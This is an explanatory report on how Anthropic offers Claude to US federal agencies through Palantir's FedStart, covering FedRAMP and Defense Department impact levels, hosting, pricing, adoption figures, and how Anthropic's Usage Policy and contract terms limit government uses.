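# Anthropic's use of Palantir FedStart to offer Claude to the US government

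## Government security levels and the 2024 defense partnership

On 17 April 2025 Palantir Technologies, an American data-analysis company with a long record of government and defense work, announced that the AI developer Anthropic would offer the Claude application to the US government through Palantir's FedStart program. FedStart lets other companies run their software in a cloud environment that already has government security approval. People use the application to chat and work with Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models. Palantir said that Anthropic would begin offering it within months to "millions of federal government employees" in civilian and defense agencies, for writing, data analysis and problem solving. The application was to meet two security standards, FedRAMP High and Defense Department Impact Level 5.

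Five months earlier, Anthropic and Palantir had announced a different arrangement with Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, that put Claude models inside Palantir's own software for classified work. The two arrangements have separate security approvals, and most of the differences between them result from what each approval permits.

### FedRAMP and the authority to operate

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) is the government-wide program for checking the security of cloud services, meaning software or computing capacity that a company runs on its own or rented machines and customers use over a network. It began in 2011, and Congress rebuilt it by statute at the end of 2022, according to FedRAMP's *Updating to 2026 Rules*. The program is meant to save work by having assessors examine a service once against a fixed set of security requirements,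 called a baseline, so that every agency can use the same file.

The traditional baselines are Low, Moderate and High, based on how much harm would follow if someone stole the data, altered it or cut off access to it. FedRAMP's *Important Considerations*, a guidance page that the program now keeps only for reference, defines Low as limited harm to an agency or individuals and Moderate as serious harm. Nearly 80% of approved services are at Moderate. High covers systems whose failure could have severe or catastrophic effects. Police records are a typical example, and health, financial and emergency-service systems often belong there too. High is the strictest baseline, but it covers only unclassified data.

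Rules that FedRAMP released in June 2026 rename Low, Moderate and High as Classes B, C and D and add an entry-level Class A below them, according to *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. The rules become mandatory on 1 January 2027, the trade publication FedScoop reported in *FedRAMP 20x widely available to cloud services*. The new labels also differ slightly in meaning, because FedRAMP describes a class as a measure of how much information a provider supplies about its service, not as the product's security level. Anthropic still uses the term FedRAMP High.

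FedRAMP approval alone does not allow an agency to use a cloud service. Each agency must also issue an authority to operate (ATO), which NIST, the federal standards institute, defines as a senior official's formal decision to let a system run and to accept the risk. FedRAMP's May 2026 draft rules require agencies to do this before using a cloud service inside a federal information system (FedRAMP, 2026). Under the draft, agencies must work from the existing FedRAMP file and may add security requirements only where the agency's head or a delegate finds a demonstrable need. People confused the two approvals often enough that FedRAMP now calls its own a "certification". The "millions" in Palantir's announcement were therefore people who could get Claude only if their agencies chose to authorize it.

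### Controlled information and the Defense Department's impact levels

Much government information is sensitive but not secret, and the formal category for it is controlled unclassified information (CUI). The National Archives' *CUI Glossary* defines CUI as unclassified information that the government creates or holds, or that others create or hold on its behalf, and that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits agencies to protect. A civilian agency can process CUI in a FedRAMP High service, but the Defense Department, also called the Department of War, also has its own scale of security levels.

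The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) sets that scale and currently defines it in the *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025). An impact level combines the sensitivity of the information with the damage that a breach could do. The four levels are numbered 2, 4, 5 and 6 because DISA merged levels 1 and 3 of an older six-level scale into others, as FedScoop reported in *DISA releases new cloud security requirement guide*.

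Impact Level 2 is for public information and for unclassified material that needs only minimal protection. DISA's *Cloud Computing Security Requirements Guide*, an earlier slide presentation, gives the text of a public website as an example. Impact Level 4 is for CUI, such as a document marked "For Official Use Only", and for other mission data, including data that directly supports military operations.

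Impact Level 5 (IL5), the level named in the FedStart announcement, covers controlled unclassified information (CUI) that its owner thinks needs more protection than Level 4 provides. It also covers unclassified data in national security systems, a legal category that includes systems for intelligence work and for commanding military forces. Impact Level 6 (IL6) covers classified information up to Secret. Top Secret material is outside the scale and comes under other rules.

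FedRAMP High and IL5 overlap a great deal. To assess a service for IL5, DISA starts from the FedRAMP High baseline and adds requirements for defense and national security data. A service can therefore hold FedRAMP High without being authorized for IL5. Any service with FedRAMP Moderate or High, however, may handle data at Level 2, the lowest level, without a written defense authorization.

Above Level 2, the department authorizes a cloud service in two steps. First, once a defense organization has sponsored the service, DISA decides whether to grant a provisional authorization, a finding that the service is secure enough for data at a given level. Then the official responsible for a particular defense customer assesses that customer's own use and issues an ATO. Each provisional authorization covers one specific cloud offering, so approval for one of Palantir's several offerings does not extend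 to anything else it hosts.

### Why an AI model needs an approved host

All these approvals apply to cloud services, not to an AI model on its own, which is software that somebody has to run somewhere. *Claude for government*, Anthropic's current product page for government buyers, says that customers get their compliance from the platform that hosts the model. This fits the legal scope of FedRAMP. According to *FedRAMP Revamp*, the law firm Crowell & Moring's account of the White House budget office's 2024 policy memorandum, the program covers cloud products and services that process or store federal information on an agency's behalf.

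Anthropic notes that AWS authorizes each Claude model separately on Amazon's government cloud, so a new release does not automatically inherit the previous model's approval.

A developer that wants federal customers can take its own service through FedRAMP or place its software with a provider that has already done so. In FedScoop's article *Palantir, Anthropic, Google deepen ties on government AI use with Claude partnership*, Jessica Salmoiraghi of the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, called FedRAMP approval "a license to participate." Anthropic had shown interest in its own authorization, FedScoop reported, but for the time being it was relying on Palantir's through FedStart.

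Using an approved host spares a company much of the work of getting its service authorized. Every layer of the service needs approval, from the machines to the application. If a company builds on unapproved infrastructure, it must bring the whole stack inside its authorization boundary, the set of components that an authorization covers, and take responsibility for all of it. A company on an approved platform inherits the security controls of the layers below its application. DISA still requires a separate assessment and authorization for the application, even where the platform already has both, because the application has to meet many of the same requirements itself. If the platform loses its defense authorization, the application may also lose its own.

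### How Claude reached government before FedStart

Anthropic first offered Claude to the US government through Amazon. In June 2024, Anthropic announced that its Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet models were available in AWS GovCloud, a part of Amazon's cloud for government workloads, and in the AWS Marketplace for the US Intelligence Community, a catalog where intelligence agencies obtain software. It suggested that agencies could use Claude to improve services to citizens, review and prepare documents, inform policy with data and create training scenarios. It also disclosed that it had made contractual exceptions to its usage rules for selected agencies.

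The model these agencies could get was not a finished product. Someone still had to connect it to each agency's data and build an interface for employees. Palantir already sold software that did this.

On 7 November 2024, Anthropic, Palantir and AWS announced a partnership to give US intelligence and defense agencies access to Anthropic's Claude 3 and 3.5 models. Palantir supplied an environment accredited at IL6 and its AI Platform (AIP), which connects AI models to an organization's data and operations. AWS supplied the underlying cloud and Amazon SageMaker, a managed service for running machine-learning models. Palantir said Claude had been available in AIP on AWS since earlier that month, and called itself the first industry partner to bring Claude models into classified environments.

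Anthropic could not easily have provided the IL6 environment itself. Palantir's federal cloud service had received provisional authorization at that level from DISA in October 2022 (Palantir, 2023). DISA requires an IL6 service to run on dedicated infrastructure, separate from the provider's other systems, and allows only providers under contract to a federal department or agency to offer one. Users connect through private links, usually to SIPRNet, the Defense Department's network for Secret communications. According to Palantir, its software packages each update for export, and operations staff transfer it to the isolated network under IL6 security procedures before it installs.

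This meant that agencies could use Claude with information classified up to Secret. Palantir listed the intended uses as processing large volumes of complex data quickly, identifying patterns and trends, streamlining document review and preparation, and helping officials make better-informed decisions "in time-sensitive situations while preserving their decision-making authorities". The first three are ordinary analysis and paperwork, but Palantir did not say which decisions Claude would help with or how close they might be to military operations.

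Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, promised "decision advantage" for the agencies' most critical missions. Kate Earle Jensen, Anthropic's head of sales and partnerships, talked about intelligence analysis, support for officials' decisions and more efficient operations. Neither cited results from government use. The announcement's only concrete example was an American insurer that had used 78 AI agents built on AIP and Claude to cut an underwriting process from two weeks to three hours. That is evidence that the combined software worked for a well-defined, repetitive business task, though it doesn't show much about how well the software would handle intelligence analysis. Palantir did not name any agency that had signed up or give a contract value.

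The commercial reasons for the partnership are easier to see. Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI*, published the next day, observed that companies already familiar with the government's complex contracting requirements had an advantage as agencies rushed to adopt AI. Amazon was a key investor in Anthropic. Scale AI was also offering a version of Meta's Llama model for defense work, under the name Defense Llama.

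On 2 April 2025, just before the FedStart deal, Anthropic announced in *Claude on Google Cloud's Vertex AI* (2025) that agencies could also use Claude models for FedRAMP High and Impact Level 2 work through Vertex AI, Google's service for running AI models. The Level 2 approval added little, since it follows automatically from FedRAMP High. Vertex AI, like the Amazon channels, gave agencies access to models, whereas FedStart was meant to give them the Claude application, in a form close to the one businesses already used.

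### The two Palantir arrangements compared

Under both the 2024 partnership and FedStart, Claude runs in an environment that Palantir got accredited, but the products are otherwise quite different. Under the 2024 partnership, officials work in Palantir's software, which calls Claude in the background. With FedStart, they use Anthropic's own application, and Palantir provides the accredited environment.

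| | November 2024 partnership | FedStart arrangement, as announced in April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Claude 3 and 3.5 models inside Palantir's AIP | Anthropic's own Claude application |
| Host | Palantir's IL6 environment on AWS | Palantir's FedStart environment on Google Cloud |
| Data level | Classified, up to Secret (IL6) | Unclassified (FedRAMP High and IL5) |
| Intended user | Intelligence and defense agencies | Federal employees generally, civilian and defense |

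Under the plan as announced, defense staff would have used either the Claude application or AIP, depending on the data. An analyst could have drafted a memo containing CUI in the application, but would have needed AIP to ask Claude about a Secret report. The IL5 half of the plan is uncertain, because Anthropic currently lists its government application as authorized at FedRAMP High and not at IL5.

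## How the FedStart arrangement works and what it delivered

Palantir's April 2025 announcement covered Claude for Enterprise, the version of the application that Anthropic sells to large organizations. Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, promised civilian and defense staff "parity with the commercial experience" in the announcement. Palantir did not state a price, the length of the agreement, or whether either company could make similar deals with others. It also did not name any agency that had agreed to use the application or give a date for either security approval.

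Anthropic now sells the resulting product as Claude for Government. Anthropic offered it at FedRAMP High within four months but does not offer it at IL5. Some of the commercial application's main features took more than a year to arrive.

### How FedStart hosts another company's software

A company that joins FedStart packages its program in containers, which bundle it with everything it needs to run. The company describes the setup in a standard format such as a Helm chart, a set of files that specify which containers to start and how to configure them. Palantir then runs the containers inside its Federal Cloud Service using Kubernetes, an open-source system for managing containers across many machines. The hosted program inherits that service's security controls, according to *Palantir FedStart*, the product's AWS Marketplace listing.

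Rubix is Palantir's hardened version of Kubernetes. Palantir's *The Rubix substrate* explains that Rubix isolates programs from one another, encrypts data throughout the environment, and authenticates and logs every interaction between programs. Rubix replaces every machine within 48 hours, so an attacker who breaks into one can't use it as a permanent foothold. Palantir's deployment software, Apollo, installs an update by starting the new version beside the old one and gradually moving traffic to it if it works.

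Palantir's 2023 brochure for FedStart, *The Future of GovTech*, claims that the program "meets every control for FedRAMP and IL5". That can only be true of the hosting environment, because the developer still has to test the application, control who can administer it and document changes.

Palantir announced in December 2024 that it had two FedRAMP High authorizations. One covers a service for Palantir's own products. Palantir said the other, Palantir Federal Cloud Service – Supporting Services, covers other companies' commercial software that runs on the same Kubernetes infrastructure. Claude for Government comes under Supporting Services, so agencies have to look for it under Palantir's name in FedRAMP's public catalog.

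FedRAMP's *Palantir Federal Cloud Service* listing dates the certification to 19 November 2024, five months before Palantir announced the deal with Anthropic. The listing also shows totals of 6 authorizations and 23 reuses for the whole service, but not how many agencies have authorized Claude.

Each agency must still grant its own authorization to operate (ATO), using the security file it requests from FedRAMP. According to the AWS Marketplace listing, FedStart can cut the time this takes from years to "months or even weeks", but this is a sales estimate not backed by case data.

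### Who does what

Palantir runs the hosting environment and does much of the compliance work. According to an AI-generated summary in the AWS Marketplace listing, the fee covers encryption, logging, authentication and vulnerability scanning, along with continuous monitoring, control assessments and discussions with the government about authorization.

Anthropic builds the application and deals with the customers. Agencies sign their contracts with Anthropic and pay it, and they do not need a separate arrangement with a cloud provider, according to Anthropic's *Bringing Claude Code and Claude Cowork to government* (2026). They can also buy through Carahsoft, which resells software to government. FedRAMP requires Anthropic to issue a formal change notification when it makes a major addition to the application. Anthropic also handles customer support, and its *How to get support for Claude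 for Government* warns administrators not to give the support bot sensitive information, because the help page is outside the FedRAMP boundary.

Google Cloud's announced role was to supply the infrastructure for the application. Palmer (2025) wrote in *Google Public Sector and Palantir collaborate to bring Google Cloud to FedStart* that Anthropic would be the first software company to use FedStart on Google Cloud. The model itself could run elsewhere. Palantir said the application could use several inference services, which run a model and return its answers, such as Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI.

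The agency also has to connect Claude to its staff login system, install the application on its devices and divide users into organizations, which might correspond to bureaus or programs. Each user needs a "seat tier", which determines which models they can use and how much. According to Anthropic's administrator guide, someone without a tier can sign in but can't send Claude a message.

### The path of one prompt

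Suppose a benefits officer at a federal agency wants Claude to summarize a long policy document. The officer opens Claude Desktop, Anthropic's application for personal computers, and chooses to sign in with the agency's account. The application shows a pairing code and opens a browser, where the agency's identity system checks who the officer is. The officer then confirms that the codes in the browser and the application match. Anthropic describes this sequence in its deployment instructions.

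When the officer sends the prompt, the application passes it to the Claude for Government service over an encrypted connection. The service forwards it to a model inside the FedRAMP High boundary, and the answer returns by the same route. Anthropic's *Security and data handling* says that the service records metadata about each request but not its content, and that the conversation stays on the officer's computer.

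Some of the layers in between are inferred. Anthropic confirms that the product runs on FedStart, so the service that receives the prompt is presumably a group of containers on Palantir's Kubernetes system. The cloud underneath is less certain. Google Cloud was the announced host, but Anthropic's current security documentation doesn't name one, and Palantir also offers FedStart on AWS. The documentation also doesn't identify the service that runs the model. Bedrock and Vertex AI are both plausible, since each offers Claude at FedRAMP High.

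Anthropic says it cannot view these conversations because transcripts stay on the workstation and its service does not log requests or responses. This does not directly address whether Palantir's staff could see a prompt as it passes through systems Palantir operates. An agency's security reviewers would have to determine that from the non-public authorization documents.

Only web search sends traffic outside the boundary. An administrator has to accept a disclosure about this before turning search on. By default, Claude rewrites each query as a generic request without identifying details, shows the officer the exact text, and waits for approval. The search provider has agreed with Anthropic not to retain any data.

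Storing conversations on the officer's computer limits what Anthropic holds but gives the agency more to protect. The application does not encrypt the stored conversations, so their security depends on the computer's disk encryption. Programming sessions also run on that computer. On Windows, the commands Claude issues in those sessions run without an operating-system sandbox, which would restrict the files and network addresses they can reach. FedRAMP approval of the hosting environment does not resolve these risks, so an agency has to consider them when deciding whether to grant an ATO.

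### Delivery at FedRAMP High

The exact launch date of Claude for Government is unclear, but it was on offer by 12 August 2025, when the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, announced a deal that included the product and said it supported FedRAMP High work (GSA (2025)). This was just under four months after Palantir's announcement, so the FedRAMP High version was available within months, as promised.

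The product still lagged some way behind the commercial one. According to an Anthropic help page, as late as July 2026 it did not include Claude Code, the company's programming tool, or Claude Cowork, which carries out longer tasks using files on a person's computer. Anthropic added both on 7 July in a public beta of Claude for Government Desktop.

The desktop version of Claude for Government left beta and became generally available at about the start of October, according to Anthropic's *Claude for Government is now generally available* and Hale's *Anthropic wants to get Claude working across all Government arms* (2026). Agencies had already been able to buy Claude for Government for more than a year. The command-line version of Claude Code and an integration with Microsoft 365 were still in early access.

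Anthropic acknowledges that Claude for Government still lacks some of Claude Enterprise's features. It has no web or mobile version, which limits staff who work away from an agency computer. Conversations and projects also don't sync between devices because they are stored locally.

In model access, the government service has been closer to the commercial one. Anthropic says that new models typically arrive shortly after their commercial release. In September 2026, Teresa Carlson, its new head of global public sector, said that Fable 5.1, then Anthropic's latest frontier model, was available to any agency that needed FedRAMP High (FedScoop, *Anthropic adds Fable 5.1 to Claude for Government*, 2026).

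### What happened to IL5

Anthropic's public descriptions of the application have not matched the IL5 promise. In August 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible AI that meets government needs* listed Claude for Government at FedRAMP High and mentioned IL5 in connection with the models available through cloud providers. By November 2026, Anthropic explicitly said that neither Claude for Government nor Vertex AI was an IL5 environment.

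Carahsoft's *Anthropic Solutions for the Public Sector* conflicts with Anthropic's statement by crediting Claude for Government with IL5 authorization. Anthropic's statement is the better evidence because it is more recent and comes from the company responsible for the product. Carahsoft's wording, "authorizations up to FedRAMP High and IL5", also matches a phrase Anthropic used in 2025 for its government products as a whole, so the reseller probably applied a description of the whole range to one product.

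It is unclear whether the companies delayed or dropped the IL5 version, or whether they ever sought DISA's approval for it. Google's Vertex AI may have been one obstacle. In April 2025 Anthropic described IL5 for Claude on Vertex AI as a future goal, which it still had not reached in November 2026. But the application could also have used Bedrock, which gained IL5 approval for Claude in June 2025, so Vertex AI can't be the whole explanation.

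The scope of Palantir's approvals may have been another obstacle. Palantir had an IL5 authorization when it announced Supporting Services, but it described the new service only as FedRAMP High. Since DISA authorizes specific cloud offerings, the earlier approval may not have covered Supporting Services or a new version of FedStart on Google Cloud. The Defense Department's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk in March 2026 probably weakened the commercial case for finishing the work.

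Anthropic directs customers with IL5 data to Bedrock in AWS GovCloud. FedScoop reported at the time that Amazon had obtained the approval, which did not involve Palantir's hosting. Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock* (2025) lists Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku as the first models available, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 models as possible later additions. By 30 November 2026, approved public-sector security teams could use Claude Mythos 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 in GovCloud for cyber defense, according to Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026).

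Agencies that use Amazon Bedrock can now connect Claude Desktop to their own cloud account. Anthropic says the security level is then determined by the cloud region. A defense office could in principle use the Claude application at IL5 this way, subject to the Pentagon's restrictions on Anthropic, but it would need its own arrangement with Amazon. FedStart was supposed to make such an arrangement unnecessary.

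Anthropic also lists Claude for Government as "in pilot" for classified work, but does not identify the host or the agencies taking part. It is therefore unclear whether the pilot uses FedStart or Palantir's 2024 classified partnership.

### Prices

In August 2025, Anthropic agreed with GSA to offer both Claude for Enterprise and Claude for Government to all three branches of the federal government. GSA described the price as $1 per agency for up to a year. Later accounts called it $1 per user or $1 a month, but GSA's description is probably right, because GSA negotiated the agreement and Carahsoft's terms also set the price by organization.

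The offer was narrower than the publicity suggested. GSA promised access to Anthropic's "frontier models", but *OneGov Initiative*, the reseller Carahsoft's page for the deal, limited customers to the Haiku and Sonnet models, which excluded the larger Opus models. Defense contractors and state and local governments did not qualify and paid the standard price, which Anthropic still listed in July 2026 as $60 per seat per month, with usage limits but no extra charge for use. At that rate, a 1,000-person office would have paid $720,000 a year.

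With the desktop beta in July 2026, Anthropic began selling usage in prepaid blocks with a hard spending cap, meant for agencies that must stay within appropriated funds. By November it charged no fee per seat. This pricing makes Claude cheaper to provide to occasional users, but heavy use, such as long programming tasks, can cost far more than a flat subscription would have.

Carahsoft had listed 10 August 2026 as the end of the $1 offer, but it was still running in September, when Anthropic extended it by a month, according to *Anthropic extends $1 per user OneGov deal by a month* (Robles, 2026). On 27 October, GSA announced a new agreement with a 40% discount on usage and no minimum purchase, according to *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026). The discount also applies to state, local, tribal and territorial governments.

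Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA to bring Claude to all levels* (2026) puts the government's expected savings at $1 billion. A 40% discount saves that much only if the usage would have cost $2.5 billion at full price, and agencies have not committed to buying any particular amount.

### Evidence of use

When the $1 offer began, Anthropic's *Offering expanded Claude access across all three branches of the U.S. government* (2025) named three public bodies that had chosen Claude. It said that 10,000 scientists and researchers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory used Claude every day, and that the District of Columbia's health department used it to help residents in several languages. It also cited a Defense Department agreement worth up to $200 million. It did not say that any of the three used Claude for Government, so these examples reveal little about the FedStart arrangement.

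Anthropic said that about 500 federal, state and local organizations were using Claude in some form by October 2026. Weekly users of Claude for Government had risen about eightfold since February. This increase is the most direct evidence of demand for the FedStart product, but without a starting figure it could mean growth from 1,000 users to 8,000 or from 100,000 to 800,000, so it does not show whether Claude reached the "millions" of employees Palantir had mentioned.

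### What Anthropic gains and gives up by using Palantir

FedStart let Anthropic offer a FedRAMP High product without having to build a complete government cloud environment and get it authorized. Palantir's brochure lists the expenses that a software company avoids, including consultants, outside auditors, infrastructure and engineers' time, but gives no figures. A large AI developer could afford costs that would stop a small company, so the time saved was probably worth more to Anthropic than the money.

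In return, Anthropic pays Palantir on terms that neither company disclosed in the announcement. Palantir sells FedStart at private prices, and the $1 a month shown on AWS Marketplace is a placeholder. According to the listing's summary, fees rise with a customer's business usage. If Anthropic's contract works the same way, Palantir earns more as agencies use Claude more.

Anthropic also relies on Palantir to maintain the underlying FedRAMP authorization, because Claude for Government has none of its own. If Palantir lost it, agencies could still use Claude models through Amazon or Google, but they would have to change how they buy and run the service, and might need a new ATO.

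Anthropic is now seeking its own FedRAMP Moderate authorization for Claude Enterprise through FedRAMP 20x, the program's newer approval route. FedRAMP lists the application as "in process", and Anthropic has not given a completion date. Approval would let agencies use the commercial product, including its web and mobile versions, for moderate-risk data without going through Palantir. For work that requires FedRAMP High, agencies would still need Claude for Government or one of the authorized cloud services.

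## What Anthropic lets government customers do with Claude

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* publicly lists the forbidden and restricted uses of the company's products. It applies to anyone who submits inputs to Claude, including through a cloud provider, a reseller or another company's software. It therefore covers federal employees by default, whether they use Claude for Government or Palantir's AIP, although Anthropic can agree on different limits with particular agencies.

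Anthropic's current *Usage Policy* (2026) took effect on 12 November 2026. The version in force when Palantir announced the FedStart deal dates from June 2024. Rijo's *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (2026) lists two versions from that month, effective on the 6th and the 26th. The 6 June version, Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024), is more relevant to agencies because Anthropic attached it to its 2025 contract terms for federal buyers.

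### How the rules changed between 2024 and 2026

| Subject | 6 June 2024 | 12 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | No producing, modifying, designing, marketing or distributing weapons | Also no testing weapons, mounting them on drones, or building or running software for targeting, fire control or engagement |
| Tracking | No tracking a person's location, emotional state or communications without consent | Also covers property, movements, online activity and associations, including through data collected earlier |
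| Law enforcement | No official use, except back-office work and data analysis to find missing persons | No making or suggesting decisions to investigate, charge, arrest, prosecute, sentence or release |
| Censorship | No identifying content to censor for a government | Same |
| Disinformation | No creating and spreading deceptive information | Creating it is enough; a new section covers deceptive campaigns |
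| Cyber operations | No unauthorized access to computer systems | A separate section also covers finding vulnerabilities and building attack tools without the owner's permission |

The 2024 weapons clause covered making and selling weapons but didn't mention operating them, so it didn't clearly prohibit an officer from asking Claude to pick targets for an existing missile. A ban on "battlefield management applications" would probably have covered that request, but Anthropic had listed it as an example of tracking people. The current text clearly covers such requests. Anthropic also loosened the ban on marketing and distributing weapons, which used to include lawful sales and now covers only illegal sales and transfers.

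Anthropic bans tracking people without their consent, even when an agency has a warrant. Gizmodo contrasted this with OpenAI's policy at the time, which restricted "unauthorized monitoring of individuals" and so might have allowed monitoring that the law permits. Anthropic has added data collected earlier to the ban, which makes clear that it also covers searches of an agency's existing databases. But it relaxed two related rules, so customers may now score people's trustworthiness or social behavior with notice or consent, and may use emotion recognition for medical or safety reasons.

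The approach changed most for law enforcement. In 2024, police could use Claude only for the two purposes that Anthropic had listed as exceptions, but now they can use it for anything not specifically banned. For example, a police department would have had trouble classifying a study of anonymized traffic accident data as "back office uses" in 2024, but the current policy expressly permits anonymized analysis.

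The ban on decisions, which in 2024 gave parole and sentencing as examples, now extends to suggestions about whom to investigate. The exception for missing persons is gone. Read literally, the current tracking ban would cover a search for someone who has disappeared and can't consent, though Anthropic probably did not intend that.

Anthropic has presented most of these revisions as clarifications. Its *Usage policy update* (2025) said that rewriting the law enforcement rules had not changed what they allowed, and its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of the latest changes similarly. The new wording may match how Anthropic had always applied the rules, but an agency lawyer comparing the 2024 and 2026 texts would find real differences.

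In 2024, Anthropic's disinformation rules banned fake personas that misattribute content "without consent or legal right", which arguably left room for an agency with legal authority to run covert accounts. The current rules omit that qualifier. Anthropic wrote the new section on deceptive campaigns after finding that state media outlets, government propaganda offices and commercial firms had used Claude to run fake accounts and news sites. It said the policy had already prohibited this, but in rules scattered across several sections.

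The cyber rules require permission from a system's owner, so they forbid breaking into a foreign adversary's network even if US law authorizes the operation. Agencies may use Claude for defensive work on their own systems. Security teams can apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program for access with adjusted automatic safeguards.

### Decisions about benefits and immigration

Anthropic restricts, but does not ban, the use of Claude for much of what agencies do. The current policy's list of high-risk areas includes eligibility for public benefits and decisions on immigration, asylum or citizenship status. The 2024 list named neither. An agency may use Claude's recommendations in these areas if a qualified person with the authority to change them reviews each one and the agency tells the affected person that it used AI.

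Anthropic lets an agency grant or continue a benefit on Claude's recommendation without human review, where the law permits. A denial, a reduced amount or an approval with conditions still needs a human reviewer.

Restricted and forbidden uses could be hard to tell apart in immigration work. An asylum office could have Claude recommend the outcome of a claim, subject to review, but an enforcement office probably could not ask Claude whom to detain, because the policy bans using it even to suggest detention decisions in law enforcement.

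### Exceptions for selected agencies

Anthropic can adjust all these limits by contract. The same clause in the 2024 and 2026 policies lets Anthropic tailor restrictions to a government customer's "public mission and legal authorities", but only if it judges that the contract's restrictions and safeguards are adequate to reduce the harms the policy addresses. The clause does not require Anthropic to publish an exception or name the agency that receives one.

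In June 2024, Anthropic described one set of exceptions, which let selected agencies use Claude to analyze foreign intelligence where the law allowed it. Anthropic's examples were combating human trafficking, detecting secret influence or sabotage operations, and warning of possible military activity early enough for diplomacy. It said all its other restrictions remained, including those on disinformation, censorship, malicious cyber operations, and the design or use of weapons.

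This is a meaningful assurance about those exceptions, but it does not limit what Anthropic could agree to later, because the clause does not list any restrictions that a contract must keep. An agency with a different mission could in principle negotiate an exception for something the 2024 arrangement excluded, and the public might not learn of it.

Anthropic initially limited the exceptions to models at AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2). The levels come from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which commits the company to adding safeguards as models become more dangerous. ASL-2 covered models that showed early signs of dangerous capabilities but could not yet give much practical help to someone building, for example, a biological weapon.

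In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections. According to the news report *Anthropic has new rules for a more dangerous AI landscape*, these protections were meant to make the model harder to trick into ignoring its restrictions and to help prevent it from assisting with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Under the 2024 limit, an intelligence agency could not have used Opus 4 for work that depended on the exceptions.

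It is unclear whether Anthropic formally lifted the limit. It probably no longer applies in its original form, because Anthropic later built separate Claude Gov models for national security customers, who would have wanted the exceptions to cover those models. Anthropic stated the limit in the June 2024 announcement and not in the Usage Policy, so it could have dropped the limit without changing the policy's text.

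### Terms for agencies that buy through GSA

Agencies can buy Claude through GSA's Multiple Award Schedule, a catalog of pre-negotiated contracts. GSA added Claude to the schedule on 5 August 2025. Carahsoft is the reseller for these purchases, and Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* form an agreement between Anthropic and the agency. The 2025 terms are separate from Anthropic's contract with Palantir and do not mention Palantir or FedStart.

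The contract between Anthropic and Palantir would determine whether Palantir has any role in enforcing the Usage Policy. Public information about the contract includes the April 2025 announcement and the FedStart listings on AWS Marketplace and in FedRAMP's catalog, which mainly cover hosting, security and fees. The GSA terms are therefore better evidence of what an agency itself agrees to.

Under those terms, an agency must follow the Usage Policy when it uses Claude. It must also cooperate with Anthropic's reasonable requests for information, including requests to verify how it uses the service. Except for certain updates, both sides must sign a document to change the terms. A government exception would presumably require this too, so an agency couldn't rely on a salesperson's word that a forbidden use was allowed.

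Anthropic can update the policy by emailing the agency, but the update does not apply until the current order ends, unless the agency buys more services before then or a change in the law requires it. An agency that placed a year-long order in August 2025 and bought nothing more could have kept the June 2024 rules until August 2026, although Anthropic replaced them for other customers in September 2025. Anthropic's later move to prepaid blocks of usage may have shortened such delays, if buying another block counts as buying more services.

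An agency can ask to negotiate if it considers an update a material change. But in another clause, the agency agrees in advance that these updates are not material, so the right to negotiate looks weak.

If an agency or any of its users breaches the terms, Anthropic can suspend or end access immediately upon notice, as far as federal contract law allows. It can also suspend access temporarily if it reasonably believes the service is at risk or under attack. Rijo notes that the September 2025 version of Anthropic's public policy let it act when it learned of a violation, while the current version lets it act when it suspects one. The GSA terms still require an actual breach, so it is unclear how much the new wording changes for federal customers.

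The disputes clause could limit Anthropic's power to suspend. Anthropic must keep performing while any claim under the terms is unresolved, and must comply with the decisions of the contracting officer, the government official who manages the contract. If Anthropic suspended an agency for tracking a suspect and the agency filed a claim that it did nothing wrong, Anthropic might have to restore access until the claim was settled. The suspension might instead stand because the terms allow it. The terms don't make clear which clause prevails.

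Anthropic also could not expect to recover much money if an agency broke the terms. The terms require customers to defend Anthropic if a third party sues over their violations of the policy, but exempt federal agencies. They also generally cap each side's liability at what the reseller paid Anthropic for the customer's use over the previous 12 months, which would have been about a dollar for an agency on the $1 offer.

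GSA considered overriding vendors' restrictions. In March 2026 it proposed a contract clause that would have given the government an irrevocable license to use AI systems "for any lawful Government purpose", according to the law firm Baker Botts. Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026) explains that the clause would also have taken precedence over commercial terms the government had already accepted. An agency could then have used Claude for lawful surveillance or weapons work even if the Usage Policy prohibited it. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that GSA retreated from the broad license in a June redraft.

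### What Anthropic can see

Anthropic's Safeguards Team monitors for violations but can see little of what happens in government systems. For Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI, the GSA terms state that Anthropic's technology gives the company no access to a customer's cloud instance or its content.

Anthropic records only metadata about each request to Claude for Government on FedStart. This metadata might reveal an unusual number of requests, but it would not show whether an analyst was using Claude to summarize a report or to track a suspect.

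Automatic safeguards could fill part of this gap. The current policy describes real-time safeguards that block some outputs, and Claude can also refuse a request. Neither requires an Anthropic employee to read the prompt. But both would have difficulty enforcing rules that depend on facts outside the conversation. For example, a table of someone's movements may look the same whether or not that person agreed to share it.

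Anthropic therefore depends heavily on agencies to follow the rules and to answer honestly when it asks how they use Claude. It would probably learn of a serious violation from a whistleblower, a news report or the agency itself.

### Four requests under the policy

If an agency received 40,000 public comments on a proposed regulation, an employee could ask Claude to summarize them. The public policy allows this, so the agency would not need an exception. The policy would not allow the employee to have Claude pick out critical comments for removal, which would break the censorship rule, or write fake comments supporting the regulation.

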